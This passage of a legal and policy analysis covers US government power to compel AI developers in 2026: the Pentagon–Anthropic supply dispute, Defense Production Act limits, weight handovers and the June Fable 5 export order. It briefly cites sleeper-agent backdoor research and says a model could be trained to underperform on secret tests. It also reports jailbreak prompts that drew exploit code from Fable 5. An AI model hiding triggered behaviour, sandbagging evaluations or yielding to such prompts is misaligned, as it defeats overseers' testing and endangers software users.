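| When it expects a demand | Usually lawful | Probably a crime if the aim is to defeat the demand |
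| After an order for a copy | Usually lawful, but it must still hand over the copy | Contempt of court if a judge issued the order, and probably obstruction |
| After an order to keep supplying the model | Breaks the order | Breaks the order |
| After an order to stop supplying it | Complies with the order | Lawful unless an investigation requires the weights as evidence |

A developer could safely delete retired models on a fixed schedule, as long as it suspended the schedule when a demand became likely. Speeding up deletions after a call from the Pentagon would look like obstruction. The law is less clear on an automatic system that destroyed the key whenever someone tampered with the servers. Installing it in advance might be lawful, but a judge could order the developer to switch it off, and staff who deliberately let it run would be in much the same position as staff who deleted the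 key themselves.

Developers also have reasons to keep old models, which leaves more weights that a state could ask for. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists, partly for research and partly out of concern for the models' own possible interests.

Deletion might also miss copies. American investigators can require a cloud provider to preserve a customer's files for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant. A developer that wiped its rented servers might not know that the provider had kept a copy. Even if every copy were gone, the developer would still have the training data, the code and the staff who built the model. A government with the legal power to compel supply could order the company to train the model again.

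## The Pentagon and Anthropic: compelled supply and procurement pressure

Since the Korean War, the United States has had a law that lets it compel companies to supply its armed forces. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it on Anthropic because the company would not let the military use Claude without limits. Instead of carrying out the threat, he declared Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain, and two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes.

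### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, available through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

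Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means. Once it had supplied the model to the department or to a main contractor, it could not see the users' questions, change the model or switch it off.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency can legally buy some personal data that it would need a warrant to collect itself, and a model can combine such data on millions of people. So the dispute was about uses that might well be lawful.

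On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include the phrase "any lawful use". Rozenshtein (2026) put the deadline at 180 days in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions on lawful use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

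The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

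More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

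Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue, section 3252 of the military procurement code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that the law concerns covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures would not be enough. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

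The D.C. Circuit was considering a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude presented a risk covered by the law. The majority also found no constitutional violation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

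The two rulings can both stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider punishment, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its petition argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. CCIA, an industry association, similarly criticises the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. The full court had not decided by 20 November, and seems not to have ruled by early December. Morse (2026),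 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The government's case

The government had two main arguments, and both are better than the language in which Trump and Hegseth announced the measures.

One argument is that depending on a supplier who can alter or withhold a model is itself a risk. Michael wrote in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no means of doing so, and the government dropped the point and argued instead that Anthropic could hide something harmful in the next version. The department tests each version before using it, and it offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Still, the worry has some basis. In *Sleeper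 Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic, trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the triggered behaviour. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

Lin answered that any supplier of AI models could do the same thing, and that Anthropic differed only in having criticized the Pentagon publicly. This is convincing as an account of the motive for the measures but less convincing as reassurance for the Pentagon, since a buyer may reasonably worry more about a supplier that disapproves of what the buyer does. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which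 would mean a wait that no commander would want.

The other argument is about democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that officials answerable to voters should set the terms of war. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. Amodei himself had said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

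The argument for compulsion is weakest in describing Anthropic's refusal as a "veto". Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. A company's refusal to sell does not stop an operation if another company will sell. But if only one company had a model good enough for some vital task, its refusal would come close to a veto, and the argument for compulsion would be much stronger. Congress is also elected, and Rozenshtein thinks it should set the rules for military AI. Until it does, "all lawful uses" mostly means whatever the executive's own lawyers consider lawful.

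Lin and Rozenshtein both found it odd that Hegseth threatened, in the same meeting, to treat Anthropic as essential and as a danger. A buyer can need a supplier it doesn't trust, but the two positions are harder to reconcile with the government's later actions. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

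### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act dates from 1950 and contains four powers that matter here.

1. Priority orders. The government can jump the queue, so that a company must fill its order before other customers' orders. The Pentagon does this routinely, including for software. Under Commerce Department rules a company may normally reject such an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. The department can direct otherwise.

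2. Compelled contracts. The president can require a company to accept and perform a contract if he finds it capable of doing so. Some agencies read this as covering products the company doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly.

3. Allocation. The president can distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. It has barely used the power since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

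4. Information gathering. The government can demand reports and inspect records and property. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training, their safety tests, and who held their weights and how they protected them. Trump later revoked the order.

Wilfully disobeying an order to supply is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Under the Act, companies that obey owe no damages for the results, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a developer had promised a customer secure weights, the customer would therefore have no claim over a transfer made under such an order.

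The Act's main powers were due to expire at the end of September 2026, and the evidence that Congress renewed them is indirect. On 22 October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported new money for a gas pipeline. Around the same time, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* covered a plan to raise fuel production with the Act's funds. The administration clearly considered part of the Act usable. But the power to subsidize and the power to compel come from different parts of the Act, so this spending doesn't prove that the government could still have forced a company to accept a contract in December. Congress has extended the Act many times, so a developer should not count on a lapse lasting.

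The phrase "national defence" is not a reliable limit on the Act either. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026), a critic at the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how presidents of both parties have stretched the phrase until the Act became a general tool of economic policy.

### Claude without limits, or a retrained Claude

Hegseth most probably wanted the same model without the contractual limits. Whether the Act allows this depends on whether the limits are part of the product. The government would say that the model's weights and abilities stay the same and only the contract terms change. Anthropic would say that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government is demanding a new product. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours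 the government. He seems to be right, because that power lets the government set conditions and this dispute is about conditions.

A retrained model is harder to demand because Anthropic would have to make something that doesn't exist, much as the FBI wanted Apple to do. The government would have a stronger legal case than it had against Apple, because this Act expressly grants a power to compel and its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. A court might still want a clearer statement from Congress. It would also make little practical sense for the Pentagon to order a new version from engineers working under compulsion if it feared that Anthropic would hide something in it.

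### A copy of the weights

Rozenshtein did not consider a demand for the weights themselves. A copy would be the best of the three for the government, because it could then ignore the usage limits and retrain the model itself.

The government's argument would start from the fact that the weight file already exists and Anthropic can copy it without developing anything new. The Act defines "materials" to include products and the technical information that goes with using them, and a weight file arguably fits either description. Anthropic also already delivers models to run on the systems of the department and its contractors, so it could not claim that its models never leave its own machines.

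However, Anthropic sells customers the use of its models, not the right to copy or alter the weights. A government that orders steel is entitled to the steel but not to the mill. Weights are more like the mill, because whoever holds them can produce as many answers as their computers allow.

The Act's history also helps Anthropic. The original version had a separate title that let the president requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. If the government used a compelled contract to obtain the whole means of production, it would regain much of that power. The Act's allocation power fits even less well, because it is meant for distributing scarce goods. Weights can be copied without limit, but the computing power to run them is scarce, and the government could allocate that to itself without taking the weights.

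The government may use its information-gathering power only to administer or enforce the Act, so the power is not an easy way to obtain weights, even though a weight file is literally a record. Assessing the defence industry's capabilities might justify examining a model, perhaps on the developer's premises, but would hardly justify running it on military work.

| Power | Same model without limits | Retrained model | Copy of the weights |
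|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Weak unless the Commerce Department overrides the seller's terms | Very weak, as nobody sells it | Weak, as Anthropic does not sell the file outright |
| Compelled contract | Arguable | Doubtful | Arguable, because the file exists |
| Allocation | The government's best argument | Doubtful | Weak, because copies are not scarce |
| Information gathering | No use | No use, though it could reveal how the model was trained | Perhaps an inspection, but not use |

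A demand for the weights looks legally weaker than a demand to drop the limits and somewhat stronger than a demand to retrain. The government might do better under other statutes, such as the 1948 draft law, which lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces, though lawyers would argue about whether a developer's data centre counts as a plant. Without such a statute, the president would have a weak case for seizure, since the U.S. Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills on his own authority in 1952.

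The type of demand also changes how a developer should fight it. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary order, which can come within days. Complying first works for a demand to drop usage limits, because a judge can restore them. If the demand were for a copy of the weights, as with Lavabit's key, the developer would have to resist before delivery and might risk prosecution while waiting for a ruling.

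### Four defences and their weaknesses

A developer's best defence is usually the wording of the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court has become reluctant to find vast powers in vague laws, and it recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs for this reason. But the Defense Production Act is explicitly a law for directing the economy, and a court could easily decide that Congress intended to grant the powers the government claims under it. Congress could also amend the Act to remove the defence.

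The First Amendment protected Anthropic in California because the government had punished it for speaking. Lin relied on the government's own statements, including complaints about "arrogance" and hostility in the press. A better-advised government would send a polite order to every leading developer, give a military reason and not mention politics. Anthropic would then have to argue that the order itself compels speech. That argument might work against forced retraining if courts treat decisions about a model's values as editorial choices, which is unsettled. It is much weaker against a demand for the weights, because handing over a file of numbers in confidence expresses very little.

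The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. This seldom stops a taking, since courts generally leave the owner to claim the money afterwards. The amount would be hard to establish, because nobody sells frontier weights on an open market. The government would point out that Anthropic still had a copy and could keep selling its service. Anthropic would reply that the weights are valuable only while others don't have them. If the government obtained the weights through a compelled contract, it would already have paid something, and the dispute would be about the price.

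Due process, also in the Fifth Amendment, entitles a company to notice and a chance to reply before the government takes away a protected interest. Lin found that the Pentagon had given neither. Its main fear rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected in a letter. But the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional fault in Hegseth's use of the other statute, and even Lin accepted that real urgency can justify acting before giving notice and hearing a reply. At most this defence delays the government, which can meet the requirements of due process by giving notice, reading the reply and then going ahead.

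### Irrevocable rights by contract

A government that can choose its suppliers may not need to compel them. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on draft rules from the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian agencies. The rules would require AI companies to allow any lawful use and grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems. This would be a considerable change, because federal buyers of commercial software ordinarily accept the licence the supplier offers the public.

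Under such a licence, a developer could no longer close the customer's account, and if the terms allowed "any lawful use", it would have few restrictions to enforce anyway. The government would get by agreement roughly what Hegseth threatened to get by order, without having to make a finding about national defence and probably without going before a judge. A company could refuse only by giving up federal business, a loss that a large company might be better able to survive than a small one.

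An agency that has rebuilt its work around a model has a fair reason to ask for assurance that the supplier won't withdraw it during a dispute. A licence to use the model doesn't include a right to hold the weights, so it is worth little if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops the service. A careful buyer would therefore want more protection. Companies that depend on a small software firm often have it deposit its source code with a third party, who releases the code to them if the firm fails. If a government asked for the same arrangement with weights, a developer that agreed would be adding an exception for its host state to its security promise.

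### What the limits achieved

The two contract limits did not physically prevent anything. The evidence that proved Anthropic could not sabotage Claude also proved that it could not police how Claude was used, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon respected the limits. The limits also did not keep other companies' AI out of autonomous weapons or surveillance, since OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it.

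The department worked under the limits for about two years and praised the product. To remove them, it had to negotiate, and when that failed it had to act in public, where judges, competitors' employees and the press could examine its reasons. Anthropic never signed the new terms. It kept its promise but lost its Pentagon business, and it would have lost far more without Lin's injunction. A company with less money, or one that depended mainly on defence work, would probably have given in before 27 February. Baker has observed that a government can get results from a power like this just by having it available, without using it.

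Nothing in the contract concerned who could hold the weights, so the dispute did not test Anthropic's promise to protect them.

### Has any government compelled a handover?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly known case of a government forcing a developer to surrender the weights of a frontier model. Lin recorded no demand for a copy of the weights in the events leading to the designation. This is weak evidence that no government has done so, because such demands could be kept secret. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, obliges organisations to assist intelligence work and to keep it secret. An informal request that a company granted to avoid trouble would be even harder to detect.

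The Pentagon may also have had little reason to demand the weights, because Anthropic had already deployed Claude under contract on systems that the company could not access. Lin did not have to decide whether anyone in the department or at its contractors could open the weights on those systems. If they could, the government could have copied the weights without using the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic might never have known.

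## The June 2026 export order and early government access to models

Three months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to provide Claude without limits, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop supplying its two newest models to foreigners. The order lasted less than three weeks, and no public account of the dispute mentions a demand for the weights. But by the time the order ended, Anthropic had promised the government earlier and fuller access to its models, and other developers had seen what the government could do to a company that did not cooperate.

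### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

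Accounts differ on how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work. According to his account, as summarised in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known. The company later reported that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, for much the same reason.

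Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models running.

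On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained barred, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

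### What counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public rule or consultation. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

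Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal bases. One is a 2018 statute that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter also cut off Canadians, and the second rule is a strange basis for doing so.

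Both depend on what an AI company exports when someone uses its model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. What the company exports differs across four situations.

| What the developer does | Does export law cover it? |
|---|---|
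| Sends the weights to a data centre abroad | Yes, if the department has put the model under control |
| Lets a foreign employee in the United States open the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Answers a foreign customer's question from its own servers | Doubtful |
| Answers an American customer in the United States | No |

The third row matters most because it describes nearly all of Anthropic's foreign users. The department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

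The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this to Claude. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, perhaps giving access does release its technology. In response, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares models to ordinary software. Programmers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule expressly exempts that version. Distilling a model takes more work, so it would be odd to treat it differently.

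Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool, are themselves controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which the two sides disputed. The order therefore looks fairly sound as a control on weights but weak as a control on customers' access.

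No court seems to have tested the export order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

The order was on firmer legal ground when applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, but it also did more immediate harm there. Some of the people best able to repair the model's safeguards may have lost access to the model. A permanent rule like this would also make it hard for American developers to hire abroad. It might reduce the risk of a foreign spy on the staff, but it would exclude British security engineers and do nothing to keep out disloyal Americans.

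The letter also restricted where the weights could go. No general rule has required a licence to export weights since the department abandoned its January 2025 rule, but in June the department imposed a licence requirement on a single company within hours. A developer that tried to move a copy of its weights out of the US government's control could receive such a letter before the copy left the country.

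### Stopping a model and handing it over

Export law lets the department forbid a transfer or attach conditions to it, but not force a company to give its model to the government. Lutnick therefore could not have used the same letter to demand the weights.

The export order also had different consequences from an order to hand over a copy of the weights. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales and some customers' trust, and then switched the models back on. It could comply first and argue afterwards, which would be disastrous with an order for a copy. Anthropic also kept its promise to protect the weights throughout, and an order to keep foreigners away from them reinforces that promise, if anything.

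But a halt gives the government something to trade. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic published its own list of commitments the day the controls ended. It promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside government testers, and set aside "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic described these as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and it may well have offered some of them anyway, but it was negotiating while its best products were switched off.

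### What thirty days of access means

President Trump had signed an order on early access on 2 June, ten days before the letter. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA director decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps select. Public release would normally come later. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence.

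It does not define "access", which could mean any of three things. Testers could send questions to the model on the developer's servers, as a customer does. They could test it more deeply, with the safeguards switched off and the developer's engineers helping. Or they could receive the weights and run the model themselves.

There is good evidence for the deeper testing. Anthropic's commitments describe it, and British and American testers used it in their July comparison of closed models with Kimi K3. The administration finished its detailed framework in August, and Semafor reported that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that participants might face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. An agency that knew both could more easily use a stolen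 or seized copy of the weights.

No public document shows that the framework requires developers to hand over weights, but two details leave the possibility open. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, from people briefed at the White House, that during the review the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs and limited employee access. Those environments could be the developer's own servers or the government's. The tests are also classified, and running them on a company's servers could expose the questions to its staff. The simplest solution is to run the model on a government network, as the Pentagon already does with Claude. The government would then hold a copy for at least the 30 days, and the developer would have to trust it to delete that copy.

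The executive order calls for limits on what the government does with a model, along with rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. But its terms create no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Without a separate signed agreement containing those limits, a developer would have only the kind of promise that the EU's Court of Justice found inadequate in Schrems II. Developers have reason to want such an agreement because the agencies that test a model before its release may also be the ones most eager to use it. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

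Storing model weights in government systems would also make it harder for the developer to keep its original promise to keep thieves out. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would make those systems a target. A copy of the weights would be much more valuable to thieves than those details, and the developer would have no control over its protection.

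### Pressure without a formal order

The framework is voluntary, but the government has repeatedly given developers reasons they might want to take part. In June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government and then, at the government's request, released it only to a "small group of trusted partners", according to the announcement as quoted by Mayer Brown. OpenAI had no letter from Lutnick or statute to challenge. It called the limited release a short-term step, and Axios reported at about the same time that the company considered such reviews unsustainable.

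The government also approached Meta, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). By mid-July its role had grown from testing models to choosing their first users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC's sources, reports that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, now needed government approval for their lists of partners. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC story, includes the White House's denial that it approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if companies always ask officials before proceeding but officials never give formal approval.

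Officials have been fairly open about what happens to companies that don't ask. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

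### Licensing without a published rule

The measures have a serious defence. The government had a report from a company with a strong commercial interest in Anthropic's success, and the report described a danger that Anthropic itself had warned about. Waiting for Congress would have taken months or years. Officials told Politico, in a quotation reprinted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging". Kessler said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should have the power to block dangerous releases, so he and the administration disagreed mainly about procedure.

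The outcome also partly supports the government's position. HSF Kramer suggests that Anthropic's cooperation may have resolved the matter faster than a lawsuit would have. Officials can also fairly keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review.

But secrecy about the questions doesn't justify secrecy about everything else. The White House has shown the framework only to participating companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that even allied governments can't tell whether they count as trusted partners. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime", created without explicit authority from Congress. That description seems right, because a licence normally requires an application, a standard,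 a decision and a penalty for going ahead without approval, and the American arrangement has all four. However, outsiders can't read the standard and there is no known way to appeal.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler confirmed the June order had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications normally receive. He said such assessments happen at CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, a published standard might have prevented the shutdown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald.

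Smaller companies have a different complaint. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only large developers have read the rules. A company with lawyers in Washington can ask whether its model is covered, but a newcomer has to guess. Politicians and campaigners on both the left and the right want the framework published.

Publishing the rules would also help with weight security. If the rules required the government to test models on the developer's servers and never take a copy, customers could hold both the government and the developer to that. If the rules allowed the government to take copies, a developer could no longer advertise its security without mentioning that exception.

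### Was it a kill switch?

European politicians reacted to the June shutdown within hours. Philippe Latombe, the French MP challenging the EU-US data agreement in court, called it a clear case of a "kill switch", meaning Washington's power to turn off Europe's digital services. Politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left drew similar conclusions. A European Commission spokesperson said the shutdown showed the need for more technological sovereignty.

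Christakis, who had criticised European regulators for demanding zero risk in data transfers, thinks they misread the event. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users, including Americans, but it had no quick legal way to order this. Export law can restrict only foreigners' access, emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least partly from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce than to making them stop. He thinks officials therefore used the one tool they had, export law, which happened to distinguish people by nationality. When Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, the government seemed content.

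This is persuasive about the motives on 12 June but less so about what followed. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. Whatever the government intended, some American defenders had the tool during that period while their European counterparts did not, and a hospital in Lyon, for example, had no way to get on Lutnick's list.

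The next order could also separate American customers from foreign ones much more sharply. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company learns to check nationality quickly, it will be able to obey an order like June's without cutting off any Americans. American customers, who complained loudly when they lost the model, would then have less reason to object.

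### What foreign customers can do

A contract cannot keep a model running against a valid order, but it can determine who bears the loss. A foreign customer could ask for a refund, prompt notice of any restriction, and a promise that the developer will apply for a licence on its behalf. It could also insist on the right to switch to an older model, which would have worked in June because Anthropic's other models stayed available. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their supplier contracts and plan for the sudden loss of a model. In practice, that means building products that can switch to another supplier, though a second American supplier would be little help if the US government restricted both.

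Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle powers negotiate guarantees of access. Governments can seek these from Washington, whose promise would be worth more than Anthropic's because Washington can order access cut off. The EU is in a weaker position here than it was over personal data, where it could threaten to stop transfers that American companies wanted. With AI models, it is asking for the supply to continue, and its main threat is to buy elsewhere.

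Hosting a closed American model in Europe would not protect a customer from losing access. The June letter covered re-export and transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments from the United States, and the developer can also stop providing updates or keys. A customer with open weights has its own copy and can run it without the developer's permission, so a European bank that downloaded such a model in May would have had no interruption on 12 June.

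Woodward and Rogoyski report results from the July comparison with Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, that help show how much ability the bank would give up. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the most capable closed models managed about 20 times on average. The gap is large, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. An ordinary European customer would have used Fable 5 with its unusually cautious filters on, so the practical difference in checking a customer's own software was probably smaller.

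Running a model of that size also takes a lot of specialised hardware. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. A government that keeps the weights but rents the computers from an American cloud company still depends on an American company. Relying on a Chinese developer carries other risks, including hidden behaviour in the model and pressure from the US government not to use it.

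American policy may also change. The August framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending it to open models. Officials could delay an American developer's next open release or press cloud companies to stop hosting Chinese models. They could not recall a file that a foreign hospital had already copied onto its own machines, although the hospital's model would gradually fall behind without new releases.

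## Sealed hardware and divided keys: putting weights beyond one state's reach

Contracts, lawsuits and usage policies all leave someone with access to the weights, and a state can order that person to copy them. Some engineers propose to remove that access by making the weights readable only inside a chip that nobody can open, and dividing the key among holders in different countries. Part of this technology is already on sale. It could help a developer considerably against a foreign host state, but less against the developer's own government, which can also use the model, shut it down or order the developer to build another.

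### How a sealed server works

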